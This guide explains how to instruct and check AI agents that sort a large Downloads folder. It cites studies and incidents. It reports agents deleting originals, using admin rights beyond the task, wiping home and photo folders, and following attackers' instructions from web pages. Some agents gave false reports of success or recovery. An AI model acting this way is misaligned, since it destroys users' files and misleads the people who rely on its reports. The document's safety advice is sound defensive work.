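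These aren't everyday rates, because the method kept revising an instruction until something went wrong. Between 69% and 86% of the wordings that caused harm needed at least one revision. The researchers also gave 117 confirmed wordings, unchanged, to seven other agents. Depending on the agent, 35% to 54% of the wordings caused harm in at least one of three runs, so the weaknesses weren't limited to one model. The companies have since released newer models, which may be more careful.

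Requests for a clean, tidy or minimal end state were the largest group of harmful wordings, making up 100 of the 437 found for Haiku (22.9%) and 31 of the 87 found for Opus (35.6%). These percentages cover only wordings that caused harm, so they don't measure how likely a clean-up request is to go wrong.

In one case, a user asked an agent to merge two spreadsheets into a new file and then clean up the Desktop. The agent deleted the two originals, treating them as clutter once the merged file existed. The example user faces the same risk if an agent copies her tax documents into a new folder and then deletes the originals as duplicates.

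Other open-ended phrases caused different problems. One user asked the agent to convert receipt images to PDFs and organise them "however makes sense", and the agent used administrator rights to change a system-wide policy. Another asked the agent to include "any supporting finance documents" in an email, and it attached the full spreadsheet of tuition payments. "Sort the rest", from the example user's first attempt, is similarly open-ended.

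### When an agent should ask

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent should ask only if it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the goal and improve what it does next. For work on files, the cost of a wrong guess matters as well. A question is worth asking if

$$\text{chance of a wrong guess} \times \text{cost of the mistake} > \text{cost of the interruption}$$

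An agent that is 90% sure the user wants her photos sorted by year should go ahead, because another script can re-sort them in a minute. If it is 90% sure that she no longer needs 300 old downloads, it should ask before deleting them or leave them alone.

Agents don't reliably follow such a rule. *OSWORLD 2.0* labels only 6 of its 108 tasks as requiring the agent to approach the user. On those tasks, Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0% and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%, but six tasks are too few to rank the two models. In one task, an application for a US exchange-visitor form, weaker runs submitted an incomplete application instead of asking for the missing financial evidence.

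In the larger study by Huang and colleagues, agents seldom asked about missing constraints, so a user can't count on a question such as "May I delete files?" The harness affected how often they asked. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three harnesses.

Adding "ask me if anything is unclear" is a weak remedy for an unclear instruction. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to bring out the missing information. They tested query answering, so the effect on file work could differ.

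In *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked something, and Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. The most common fault was packing several questions into one. More questions don't necessarily help. In the software tasks of *Asking What Matters* (2026), performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, partly because the answers added irrelevant material.

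When a user is away, a question from the agent holds up the work until she returns. If she leaves at nine, the agent asks at ten past, and she returns at one, she has lost almost four hours. The runs by Huang and colleagues resemble this situation because nobody replied to the agents. When the goal was missing, 95.2% of the runs in which the agent asked a question did not succeed.

The researchers also estimated how often agents would have succeeded if their questions had been answered completely, by substituting results from the fully specified version. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because so few agents asked about them.

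When an instruction leaves something out, an agent can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, counts this separately from asking and from showing no sign of noticing the gap. Stating an assumption works well when the user is away, as long as she can reverse the action. For actions she can't reverse, she can have the agent look through the folder and ask its questions before she leaves.

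### The rewritten instruction

For the example folder, "Clean up my Downloads folder" could become:

> Sort the files in my Downloads folder and its subfolders. Don't open or change anything outside Downloads. You may create folders, move files and write one list of what you moved. Do not delete, rename, overwrite, edit or convert any file, install anything, or email or upload files. Put everything I need for my 2025 tax return in a folder called "Tax 2025", including tax bills, wage statements, donation receipts, twelve monthly bank statements and all letters from Henderson, my accountant. Some are scans without searchable text, so look at those page by page. Sort the rest into "Photos", "Letters", "Spreadsheets" and "Other". If you're unsure about a file, such as whether it's a tax document, move it to "To check". If the destination already has a file with the same name, leave the one you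 were going to move where it is and list it. If a subfolder seems to belong to a program or project, leave it as it is. Before you move anything, look through the folder and send me your plan and all your questions in one message. Wait for my answer, then finish the work without waiting for me again. Stop completely if you would need to go beyond these limits, or if a command affects files you didn't intend to move. At the end, tell me how many files there were before and after, how many are in each folder, which ones you sorted without opening, which ones you couldn't read, and what you assumed. Save the list with the old and new location of every file you moved.

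The instruction takes perhaps ten minutes to write, and most of it can be reused. The user already knows all the details it requires. She can't predict every possible mistake, but she doesn't need to, because listing the few operations the agent may use also rules out some she wouldn't have thought to forbid, such as compressing old files into an archive.

| Clause | Failure it guards against | Is the wording enough? |
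|---|---|---|
| Only inside Downloads | The agent follows a search into other folders | No, access needs a technical limit |
| Only create folders, move files and write a list | The agent treats "clean up" as permission to delete | No, the user also needs a copy of the folder |
| Named tax documents | The agent guesses what counts as tax-related | Largely, and she can count the bank statements |
| Look at scans | The agent sorts by names and searchable text alone | Partly, since it may skip some |
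| "To check" | The agent guesses without telling her | Only where it recognises a doubt |
| Same-name rule | One file replaces another | No, a careless command can still overwrite files |
| Questions before the first move | The run stalls while she is away | Largely, if she sees the plan before leaving |
| Stop conditions | One error spreads to hundreds of files | No, the agent has to notice the error |
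| Report and list | The closing message hides what happened | No, the agent writes both itself |

The prohibitions are worth writing even though they don't guarantee compliance. In tests by Huang and colleagues, agents broke clearly stated constraints in only 1.3% of runs, but those runs were limited to five minutes. In the much longer jobs of *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents sometimes lost track of explicit requirements such as file formats and naming rules. Compaction can also remove part of the instruction during a long run. An occasional lapse is tolerable if it puts a photo in the wrong folder, but one deletion command could destroy the user's only copy of a tax document.

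"To check" and the stop conditions help only when the agent is unsure. An agent that confidently mistakes a property tax bill for an ordinary letter will file it under "Letters". The user can reduce this risk by naming the kinds of document she expects, but telling the agent to be careful won't remove it.

She should also check that her rules don't conflict. If she added "leave no loose files in Downloads", the agent would have to break either that rule or the one about files with the same name, and she wouldn't know in advance which.

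## Finding the right files

The rewritten instruction defines a tax document, but the agent still has to find 40 of them among 2,000 files, some with names like "scan0007.pdf". It can search in several ways, and each can miss files without any sign.

Searching also takes up much of a run. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that searches accounted for about 43% of agents' turns and 28% of the cost across several benchmarks. They then arranged one collection of documents in four ways: in a single folder or in folders nested ten deep, each with either descriptive or random file names. Agents needed 3 to 6 search turns per run in the single folder with descriptive names, and 7 to 16 in the nested folders with random ones. A turn costs money even when it finds nothing, because the harness resends the whole record of the run to the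 model. Once that record reaches 100,000 tokens, a simple search can cost as much as 10,000 tokens of new material.

### Ways of searching, and what each one misses

An agent usually starts by listing the folder, which takes little work and returns names, sizes and dates. The list may leave out subfolders and hidden files, and the harness may truncate it. In the example run, the model received only 500 of the 2,000 names. The list also doesn't show what an archive contains. In *I tried using Claude Cowork to organize 2,200 files*, a newsletter writer's account of a very similar job, 112 of the files were ZIP archives, and any of them could have held several documents.

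Searching by filename takes one command for the whole folder and works well if someone named the files with care. A search for "tax" finds "property_tax_2025.pdf" but misses a tax document saved as "scan0007.pdf". It also finds "taxi_receipt.pdf" and "python_syntax.pdf", because both names contain "tax". Users often remember a name only roughly. Anthropic suggests asking Cowork for a lost spreadsheet called "Q3_budget or something like that", and an agent that tries only that spelling would miss "Budget Q3 v2.xlsx".

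Searching the text inside files finds documents even when their names are useless. The agent has to extract the text first, because Word files and most PDFs store it in compressed form. Many scans contain only a picture of a page and no text, so the search misses them. In the example folder, 150 of the 820 PDFs gave no text.

Extracted text can also differ from what a reader would search for. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, converted a 780-page government financial report to text and counted 14,269 numbers with separators, such as 48,964.89, which a search for 48964.89 would miss. The conversion also split 1,719 words across table cells. Still, only two of twelve realistic searches gave a different result once the search ignored such differences.

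The operating system keeps an index of file names, dates and much of the text in files, known as Spotlight on a Mac and Windows Search on a PC. One query can search many folders almost instantly. But the index doesn't cover folders that the user or the system has excluded, file types it can't read, or files it hasn't processed yet. An agent can query the index only on the user's machine, and uploading a folder to a cloud computer doesn't copy the index with it.

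All of these local searches can miss files. If the agent lacks permission to read a folder, the search returns an error message, or nothing if the command suppresses errors to keep the output short. Files in OneDrive, iCloud or Dropbox may exist on the disk only as placeholders, which are listed with a name and size but whose contents stay on the provider's servers until something opens them. A text search either skips these files or downloads them all, which can take hours.

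Retrieval by meaning can find a letter about "your annual return" when the request says "tax". A program cuts each file into passages and uses a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with the request and returns the closest passages, usually a fixed number of them. If that number is 20, one search can't find 40 documents, however good the model is. Someone has to build an index of these lists beforehand and update it when files change.

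In recent tests, matching words has worked better than retrieval by meaning for finding exact facts. Tamang and colleagues used 51 questions about the financial report. An agent that searched for words and then read the surrounding lines answered 58.8% correctly. Retrieval by meaning answered 15.7% correctly, or 35.3% with the best settings. An older program that ranks passages by the words they share with the question was statistically indistinguishable from the agent, so the advantage probably came from matching words rather than from repeated searching. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) reports a similar result for 116 questions about long conversation histories, but warns that the answers often depended on exact wording. Retrieval by meaning may still find more when a user wants everything about a dispute with her landlord.

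Opening a file is the surest way to find out what it is, but also the most expensive. If a page image takes up 1,500 tokens, viewing the first page of all 150 PDFs without text would cost about $4.90 at the prices Park and colleagues paid for Claude Opus 5.5. That assumes the agent opens them one at a time, so every call sends the earlier pages again. With ten pages per call, it would cost about $1.60. Neither figure includes the model's replies. An agent that looks only at first pages will also miss a donation receipt on page 9 of a combined scan.

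Connectors let the agent search mail and cloud drives. A mailbox search for "Henderson" might turn up tax papers that the user never saved to the folder. Results usually arrive a page at a time, and an agent that reads only the first page may miss older messages. Depending on the connector, the search may not cover the text of attachments. It also covers only the accounts the user has linked, so bank statements sent to an old, unlinked address won't appear.

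### Precision and recall

Suppose the agent returns 36 files, and 30 of them really are tax documents. Two figures describe how well the search went:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{right files returned}}{\text{all files returned}} = \frac{30}{36} \approx 83\%$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{right files returned}}{\text{all right files in existence}} = \frac{30}{40} = 75\%$$

The user can measure precision by opening the 36 files. The six wrong ones might be three taxi receipts, two programming guides and a blank form. She can't measure recall this way, because in an ordinary folder nobody knows that the total is 40. The agent's report doesn't mention the ten missing files, and it would look the same if the folder held 60 tax documents.

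| Missing files | Why the search missed them | What would find them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 scanned letters | They contain no text | Looking at the pages |
| 2 photographs of receipts | The agent searched only text | Looking at the photographs |
| 2 letters from Henderson | They don't contain the word "tax" | Searching for his name |
| 2 bank statements | The PDFs need a password | The user, who has the password |

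*Analytical Search* (2026) argues that missing evidence often does more damage than a moderate number of irrelevant results. This is true of a tax return, where a missing receipt can cost money and six wrong files take a minute to set aside. But irrelevant documents do more harm if the agent then uses them to write or edit other files.

A second search can expose the gaps if it works differently from the first. Say the agent now ignores words and looks at the first page of every PDF and photograph. It finds 24 tax documents, of which 18 were in the first result. The other six are the scanned letters and the photographs. Since the first search had found 18 of these 24, its recall was probably around 75%. The same numbers give an estimate of the total:

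$$\frac{30 \times 24}{18} = 40$$

Ecologists use this calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The two searches found 36 tax documents in total, so about four are probably still missing. With numbers this small, the estimate could easily be off by five.

The calculation assumes that finding a document in the first search doesn't make the second search more likely to find it. Two text searches with different keywords violate that assumption because both miss the scans. If 23 of the 24 documents in the second result were already known, the estimate would be 31, and the user would wrongly think the search was almost complete.

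Telling the agent to keep looking may not help much either. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested agents on finding the papers that had inspired new research. The first 100 results of an ordinary retrieval program contained 70% of the right papers, and the agents found almost none of the rest. They also left out or ranked low many that the program had found. Two agents kept only 57% and 48% of them near the top of their own rankings.

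People who review scientific literature have a similar problem. According to *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026), most methods for deciding when to stop set a target recall, such as 70%, and end the search once it has probably been reached. For the tax return, 70% recall would leave out twelve documents. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a benchmark that rewards complete lists, describes judging whether a search is complete as perhaps the most critical ability for agents to develop. Until they have it, the user needs to supply a stopping rule, such as the number of bank statements she expects.

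### Stopping early and trusting appearances

An agent that stops at the first plausible match may return one bank statement when there are twelve, or search the mailbox but not the documents folder. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports many errors of this kind. The study used a Linux desktop built for a fictional user, Michael Scott from the sitcom *The Office*, with 17 web applications, 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions and a folder of personal documents. Six models attempted 184 tasks, such as working out how much he usually tips. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, met every requirement on 55.4% of the tasks. It succeeded on 66% of those involving one application and 36% of those involving seven or more.

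The researchers sorted 884 failed requirements by cause. In 354 cases the agent declared the task finished too early, and in 323 it never opened an application it needed. One agent searched the chat history at length but never read the relevant file in the Documents folder. The two OpenAI models accounted for 235 of the early stops and Opus for only 28, so the risk depends a good deal on the model. The benchmark mostly tests records in applications, so it can't show how often agents overlook a scan in a nested folder.

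An empty search result can mean that the file doesn't exist, that the search used the wrong word, or that the command never reached the right folder. The agent may receive the same blank output in all three cases, and so report that there is no 2025 wage statement when the search missed it. To check, the agent can run the same search for a document it knows is there. If that also returns nothing, the problem is in the search method.

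Agents also infer a file's contents from its name or type. In the newsletter writer's Downloads folder, Cowork first sorted everything by extension, so a photographed receipt would have gone to "Images". It later improved on this by reading documents with names like "file (1).pdf" and suggesting better names. The writer considered about 70% of the suggestions accurate, so a user who relied on them would still be misled fairly often.

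### Versions and duplicates

A folder may hold "return_draft.pdf", "return_final.pdf" and "return_final2.pdf", and the agent has to decide which one to use. File names are weak evidence, because people keep editing files called "final". The modification date can mislead too, since copying or downloading a file may change it. A signature, a submission number or a date inside the document is usually more reliable.

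The newest version of a file isn't always the right one. If the user needs a record of what she told the tax authority, she needs the return she filed, even if she edited a draft afterwards. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for office work, notes that a report may depend on a particular version of a workbook.

*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the simulated files of five office workers. The 20,476 files were in folders up to eight levels deep and included obsolete drafts and several versions of the same document. A task required about five files on average, and the agent had to work out which ones. On a subset of 100 tasks, agents met 43% or 45% of the grading criteria on average (the paper gives both figures), and the best met about 60%. Human experts, who could use agents as assistants, met 80.7%.

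Tracing file versions and understanding files in different formats were among the agents' weakest abilities. Tang and colleagues report that agents can choose an outdated version because they fail to distinguish a recent file from one whose name merely suggests it is recent. A user who knows which version she wants should therefore name it in the instruction.

Exact duplicates are easier to handle. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and two files with the same checksum are almost certainly identical. The agent can calculate checksums for all 2,000 files with one command. But a scan and the original PDF of the same letter have different checksums, as do two downloads of one bank statement if the bank adds the download time. Missing these duplicates can hide a gap. If the agent reports twelve monthly statements but two are for March, another month is missing. The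 agent should group the copies, name the one it would use, and leave the others where they are.

### Failing to find and failing to understand

*HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian et al., 2026) tested agents on more than 2,000 personal files from several people's computers, combined into three profiles. Some of the 581 questions concerned facts, such as which class a set of notes came from, while others required conclusions about a person's habits or plans. ChatGPT's agent mode did best, answering 62.8% of the factual questions and 48.3% of the others correctly. It often took 10 to 15 minutes per question. The table shows its results for each profile.

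| Profile | Documents as a share of all files | Factual questions | Habits and plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student who makes online content | 27.4% | 31.2% | 35.0% |
| Legal executive | 79.9% | 90.3% | 55.0% |
| Financial analyst | 83.5% | 67.0% | 55.0% |

About two thirds of the student's files were images, videos and recordings, and the files involved more people whom the agent could mix up. The example folder has 610 images among its 2,000 files, so it is probably harder than the legal executive's and easier than the student's.

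One question was what the user usually did each week for their health. An agent built on GPT-5.2 invented a file called "Health_Journal_2024_Q4.txt" and then claimed it couldn't open the file. A program that searched by meaning returned Walmart's annual report. ChatGPT's agent mode found real health records but misunderstood them, attributing the user's routine to the user's pet.

Yang and colleagues conclude that most failures happen after the search, especially in interpreting the contents. Their figures only partly support this. For one type of question, ChatGPT's accuracy was 56.5% on items that required searching and 28.5% on items that required interpretation, but for the other type the figures were 49.1% and 55.5%. The paper's tables also seem inconsistent about which type is which.

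*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) gives clearer results for 366 questions on which some agents retrieved the necessary evidence and others didn't. Agents that missed the evidence answered 2.2% correctly. Those that found it answered 73.8% correctly, so they still got about a quarter wrong. Where agents disagreed, the correct ones made 14 fewer searches on average, which suggests that an agent that searches for a long time is more often struggling than being thorough.

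A list of the files the agent opened lets the user tell the two failures apart. If a missing tax document isn't on the list, the search failed, and another search method may find it. If the document is on the list, the agent probably misjudged it or read too little of it. A clearer definition of a tax document or a better model might help in that case, but more searching won't.

The three benchmarks of personal and office files tested models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer models would probably score higher. None measured how many of 40 scattered documents an agent finds, so nobody can tell the user what share of the relevant documents in her folder an agent would find.

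### A search that the user can check

It helps to make the search a separate job, in which the agent may read files but not move them. The user can then review the list before anything changes. The instruction should require the following:

1. **Criteria.** The agent states what counts as a tax document, what doesn't, and how many of each kind to expect. It asks about borderline cases, such as a draft return, before it starts.
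2. **A search log.** For every search, it records the place, the method, the search words and the number of results, including searches that found nothing. It notes any result that the harness cut short.
3. **A different second method.** After searching the text, it looks at the scans and photographs. If this turns up new tax documents, it tries a third method, such as searching for the names of people and banks.
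4. **Near misses.** It lists the files it considered and rejected, with a reason of a few words. The user can read 20 such lines in a minute or two and may recognise a document that the agent didn't.
5. **Unopened files.** It lists files with passwords, damaged files, cloud files it couldn't download, and folders it had no permission to read.

For the example folder, the report might begin like this:

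> I listed 2,000 files in Downloads and its subfolders. I searched the text of 1,100 files, looked at 758 scans and photos, and listed the contents of 25 archives. I judged 115 files, such as installers and videos, by type alone. I couldn't open 2 PDFs, which need a password. I found 38 tax documents and 9 near misses. The bank statements for May and October are missing.

The five groups add up to 2,000, so the report accounts for every file. Banks often protect statements with a password, so the user would try the two locked PDFs first.

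## Moving, renaming and deleting files

Once the agent has listed the 40 tax documents, it has to move them. Unlike a poor search, which leaves the folder unchanged, a poor move can destroy a file, often without an error message.

The model works only from the record of the run, so it may rely on an hour-old file listing, the apparent success of an earlier command, or a folder name that suggests the contents are disposable. The operating system applies each command to what is actually on the disk and returns an error only if it can't carry the command out.

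### Five files in, one left

Suppose the agent creates a folder called "Taxes" and then tries to move five documents into it one by one. The first command runs in the user's home folder but the later ones run in Downloads, so "Taxes" isn't where the agent assumes it is.

On a Mac or Linux computer, the usual command for moving files, `mv`, can also rename them. If Downloads contains a folder called "Taxes", running `mv wages.pdf Taxes` there moves the file into that folder. If the folder doesn't exist, the same command renames the file to "Taxes".

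| Command | Files left in Downloads | What "Taxes" is |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5 | Doesn't exist |
| Move wages.pdf to Taxes | 5 | The wage statement |
| Move bank.pdf to Taxes | 4 | The bank statement |
| Move donation.pdf to Taxes | 3 | The donation receipt |
| Move henderson.pdf to Taxes | 2 | The accountant's letter |
| Move property.pdf to Taxes | 1 | The property tax bill |

Starting with the second move, each file overwrites the previous one. The commands return no output, just as when a move succeeds, so the agent reports that it has moved five documents to "Taxes". The user finds an item called "Taxes" in Downloads and may think it's a folder until she tries to open it. The other four documents are gone and aren't in the Trash. If the agent moved all 40 tax documents this way, she would lose 39.

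This happens only if the files move one at a time, as they do when a script works through a list. If one command names several files and the target isn't a folder, `mv` fails. It also fails if the agent writes a slash after the folder name (`Taxes/`) or gives the full destination (`Taxes/wages.pdf`), because both forms require the folder to exist.

Files can overwrite each other even when the folder is in the right place. Banks often give every download the same name, so the user may have twelve monthly subfolders that each contain a "statement.pdf". An agent that moves all twelve files into "Tax 2025" could leave her with only the last one it moved.

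Renaming files in the wrong order can overwrite them. Suppose an agent has to add 1 to the number of each photo, from 001 to 610, to make room for a new one at the start. If it begins by renaming 001 to 002, it overwrites the existing 002. The next command renames the same photo to 003, and so on, until only that photo remains, now called 611. Starting from the highest number avoids this, as does giving every file a temporary name first.

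### The Gemini CLI case

A case from July 2025 resembles the "Taxes" example, though its cause is uncertain. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google command-line agent. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), he asked it to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. The agent's command to create the new folder failed, but the agent didn't detect this and went on to move the files. When Gupta couldn't find them, it tried to retrieve them from the folder that had never existed, then told him it had lost his data. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records his claim that the moves overwrote all but one file.

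Gupta concluded that Windows had renamed every file to the same name, but he worked this out with the help of AI and said he knew almost nothing about the Windows command. Programmers discussed his account on Hacker News, in a thread copied on frontpage. According to the commenters, the command will not move several files to a single target that doesn't exist. It also asks for confirmation before overwriting a file when a person types the command, though perhaps not when a script runs it. One commenter pointed out that the last file should have appeared under the new name, but Gupta's listing showed no such file.

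It seems fairly clear that the agent carried on without checking that the folder existed, but much less clear what happened to the files afterwards. Listing the new folder before the first move would have exposed the problem.

### Deleting the wrong folder

When a person deletes a file with the mouse, the computer normally moves it to the Trash or Recycle Bin. The command `rm` removes it directly. With the options `-rf`, it removes a folder and everything inside it without asking.

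The agent may misjudge what a name refers to. In July 2026, several users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that the model GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. The deletions involved `$HOME`, the name commands use to find a user's home folder, which contains their documents, downloads and desktop. According to a statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, reproduced by Willison (2026), the model tried to make `$HOME` refer to a temporary folder and later deleted the real home folder by mistake. This could happen if, for instance, the new meaning applied only to one command and the deletion ran in the next.

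One of those users was the investor Matt Shumer. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, he had given Codex a clean-up task, during which a helper agent deleted most of the files in his Mac's home folder before he could stop it. OpenAI called such cases extremely rare and said they mostly occurred when users had granted full access and were running Codex without a sandbox or automatic review. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relies on another outlet's reporting, says OpenAI changed Codex in August so that it checks the target before deleting.

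The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* adds that OpenAI had described this tendency in the model's system card. The model may look for another way to reach its goal and take a destructive step instead of asking. Standing instructions to be especially persistent make this more likely. The stop conditions in the user's instruction therefore matter even more when she plans to be away.

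An agent can also misjudge which of two copies is the spare. Fortune (2026) reports that a user named Grigorev had an AI agent clean up duplicates after a small mistake in setting up a new laptop. Because of that mistake, the agent misjudged what was real and what was safe to delete, and it erased his live production system. He eventually recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff.

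### Fifteen years of photos

The case closest to the example job involved Claude Cowork. In February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked it to organise his wife's desktop. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, he also allowed it to delete temporary Office files. Davidov said it deleted a folder of more than 15,000 family photographs taken over 15 years. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* treats this as an allegation, and the published accounts are all based on what Davidov posted.

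Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, quotes a screenshot of Claude's explanation that its script had run `rm -rf` on the existing "photos" folder, mistaking it for a separate, empty one. Davidov said the agent had been trying to rename something.

Neither account explains how an agent could mistake one folder for two. Capitalization may be the cause, though nobody has confirmed this. Most Mac disks treat "Photos" and "photos" as the same name, so if an agent creates "Photos" and later deletes "photos" as a leftover, it deletes the only folder.

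The command `rmdir` would have prevented the loss. It removes only empty folders and otherwise returns an error, so an agent that wrongly assumes a folder is empty deletes nothing. Agents may still use `rm -rf` because Macs often put a small hidden file in a folder that looks empty, which makes `rmdir` fail.

Davidov found nothing in the Trash, because the photos had been deleted through the terminal. They had also disappeared from iCloud. He didn't explain why, but synchronisation was probably the cause. iCloud Drive keeps the copies on a user's devices and on Apple's servers the same, so deleting a file on the Mac removes it everywhere else. This makes a synchronised folder a poor backup against an agent's mistakes. Moving a file out of such a folder can also remove it from the other devices.

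NDTV reports that Time Machine, the Mac's backup program, and ordinary recovery tools didn't help either. Apple's support staff then directed Davidov to an iCloud function that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he downloaded them again. He was lucky to notice so quickly, since a user who seldom opens her old photographs could easily have missed the deadline.

### What 290 reports show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader picture than news stories, which tend to feature the most dramatic losses. It collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026, excluding duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums,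 blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, including Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32) and Copilot (28).

The analysis of consequences covers 207 of the 290 reports, 158 about actual harm and 49 about demonstrated attacks. The other 83 described weaknesses that hadn't yet caused any known damage. In the 207, the agent most often wrote to files it should have left alone (44%), for example by replacing their contents with invented data or emptying them. Deletions made up 39%, and leaked passwords and other secrets 17%. A user who worries only about deletion would therefore overlook the largest group. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder the agent was working in.

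The agents seldom pointed out the damage. Where the reaction was known, 68% carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% recognised the harm and apologised, and 11% gave false accounts, such as invented test results or recovery steps. One agent erased a file and immediately afterwards reported that no problems had occurred.

In 40% of the reports with a known outcome, the user couldn't fully reverse the loss, which was total in 23% and partial in 17%. Another 29% described damage that took substantial effort to repair, and 31% described damage that was easy to fix. The easy repairs often relied on Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of a project's files. Most programmers use it, but hardly anyone uses it for letters and scans.

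The researchers also looked for causes in all 290 reports and found that the model was a contributing cause in 168. A report could have more than one cause.

| What the model did | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pursued the wrong goal | 76 | Deleted files it was supposed to archive |
| Went beyond the task | 50 | Deleted all of a project's code when told to delete only its own files |
| Ignored an instruction | 38 | Acknowledged a rule and then didn't follow it |
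| Lost an instruction from its context | 28 | Compaction removed the rule during a long session |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 27 | Wiped a whole drive because of faulty quotation marks |
| Followed an attacker's instructions | 21 | Leaked secrets after reading a web page |

Agents sometimes delete the wrong files because of a mistake in the wording of a command. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named ~ (a tilde). An unquoted tilde in a command means the home folder, so the agent deleted the home folder. But incorrect tool use like this accounts for only 27 reports, compared with 76 for wrong goals and 50 for excessive scope. An agent that deletes files it should archive may write a correct command, so technical checks on its commands won't catch the mistake. To prevent it, the user has to know beforehand what the agent intends to do.

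Failures of the harness's safeguards contributed to 218 reports, and the way users approved actions contributed to 105. The same researchers built a file system, YoloFS, to address both problems.

The study can't show how often any of this happens, because nobody knows how many runs ended without a complaint. For the same reason, the counts don't show that Claude Code is riskier than Copilot, since Claude Code may have had more users who report faults publicly. Most of the reports concern coding agents on people's own machines, where the files and users' habits differ from those in the example. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output.

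People also mostly report the losses they notice. In 83% of the reports where the timing was known, the user noticed the harm immediately, and in 10% only later. The other 8% were mostly silent leaks that security researchers had uncovered. In a folder of 2,000 old files, the share of unnoticed losses is probably much higher, since the user may not look for a letter from 2019 until she needs it. The recovery figures may be too low, because someone who restores a file in a minute has little reason to report it.

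*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of coding agents, found data loss in 31.1% of the incidents it examined. Tasks that changed something caused the vast majority of severe incidents, while read-only tasks were comparatively safe. This is another reason to search for files in a separate step from moving them.

*LPS-Bench* (2026) measures how safely agents plan long jobs in seven areas of work. File tasks had the lowest success rate for 10 of the 13 models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 85.9% of them, its best result in any area. The areas differ in their mix of tasks and risks, so the benchmark can't establish that file work is harder in itself. Newer models may also behave differently.

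### A safer order of work

The user can arrange the job so that a wrong assumption shows up before she loses a file. She should first copy the folder to a disk that doesn't synchronise with anything, because the other precautions can detect a loss or make it less likely but can't restore a file.

Next, the user needs a manifest, a list of every file with its path, size and checksum. The agent can write a script to produce it, but the script should save the list directly to a file, because a list the model types from memory could contain the same errors as its reports. The user then moves the manifest out of Downloads so that the agent can't change it by accident. After that, she shouldn't save anything to Downloads, since a new file would change every later count.

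Before anything moves, the agent writes its plan as a table with one row for each of the 2,000 files. Part of it might look like this:

| Current path | New path | Reason | Opened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| scan0007.pdf | Tax 2025/scan0007.pdf | Property tax bill | Yes |
| march/statement.pdf | Tax 2025/march/statement.pdf | Bank statement | Yes |
| april/statement.pdf | Tax 2025/april/statement.pdf | Bank statement | Yes |
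| IMG_2210.jpg | Photos/IMG_2210.jpg | Photo of a dog | Yes |
| setup_v3.exe | Quarantine/setup_v3.exe | Old installer | No |

A script can check the whole table in seconds. It should confirm that every current path exists, that no new path appears twice or already belongs to another file, and that there are 2,000 rows. It should ignore case when comparing paths, since the disk may ignore it too. In the example, the two bank statements keep their monthly subfolders, so their paths don't collide.

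The user has to look for bad decisions herself, because a script can't recognise them. If she sorts the table by new path, the tax documents appear together, followed by everything the agent wants to discard. If the agent has misunderstood its goal or is about to go beyond its task, the sorted table will often show it. The agent could still type different commands after she approves the table, so it should use a script that reads the moves directly from the approved table.

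The agent then runs that script on 20 files. A random selection would catch only common faults. If a fault affects a share *p* of the files, the chance that at least one of them is among the 20 is

$$1-(1-p)^{20}$$

A trial on 20 randomly chosen files has an 88% chance of including at least one affected file if a fault affects one file in ten, but only an 18% chance if it affects one in a hundred. Deliberately choosing awkward files is better. These include files with spaces, apostrophes or accents in their names, two files with the same name, a file deep in a subfolder, and one that exists only in cloud storage. After the trial, the user opens a few of them in their new locations. If the agent then changes the script, it has to repeat the trial, because the earlier trial tested a different version.

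For the remaining files, the script must never overwrite an existing file. On a Mac or Linux computer, `mv -n` leaves a file where it is if the new name already exists. It may do this silently, so the script also has to list the files that didn't move. The script should create each folder, confirm that it exists, and always use the full destination path. It should also log the old and new paths before each move, so that if the laptop goes to sleep after 900 files, the user can see how far the job got.

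Working in batches of about 200 files limits the damage further if the script counts the files after each batch and stops when the number is wrong. In the "Taxes" example, this check would have stopped the loss after the first batch. Checking after every file would have been slower but would have saved all but one of the documents.

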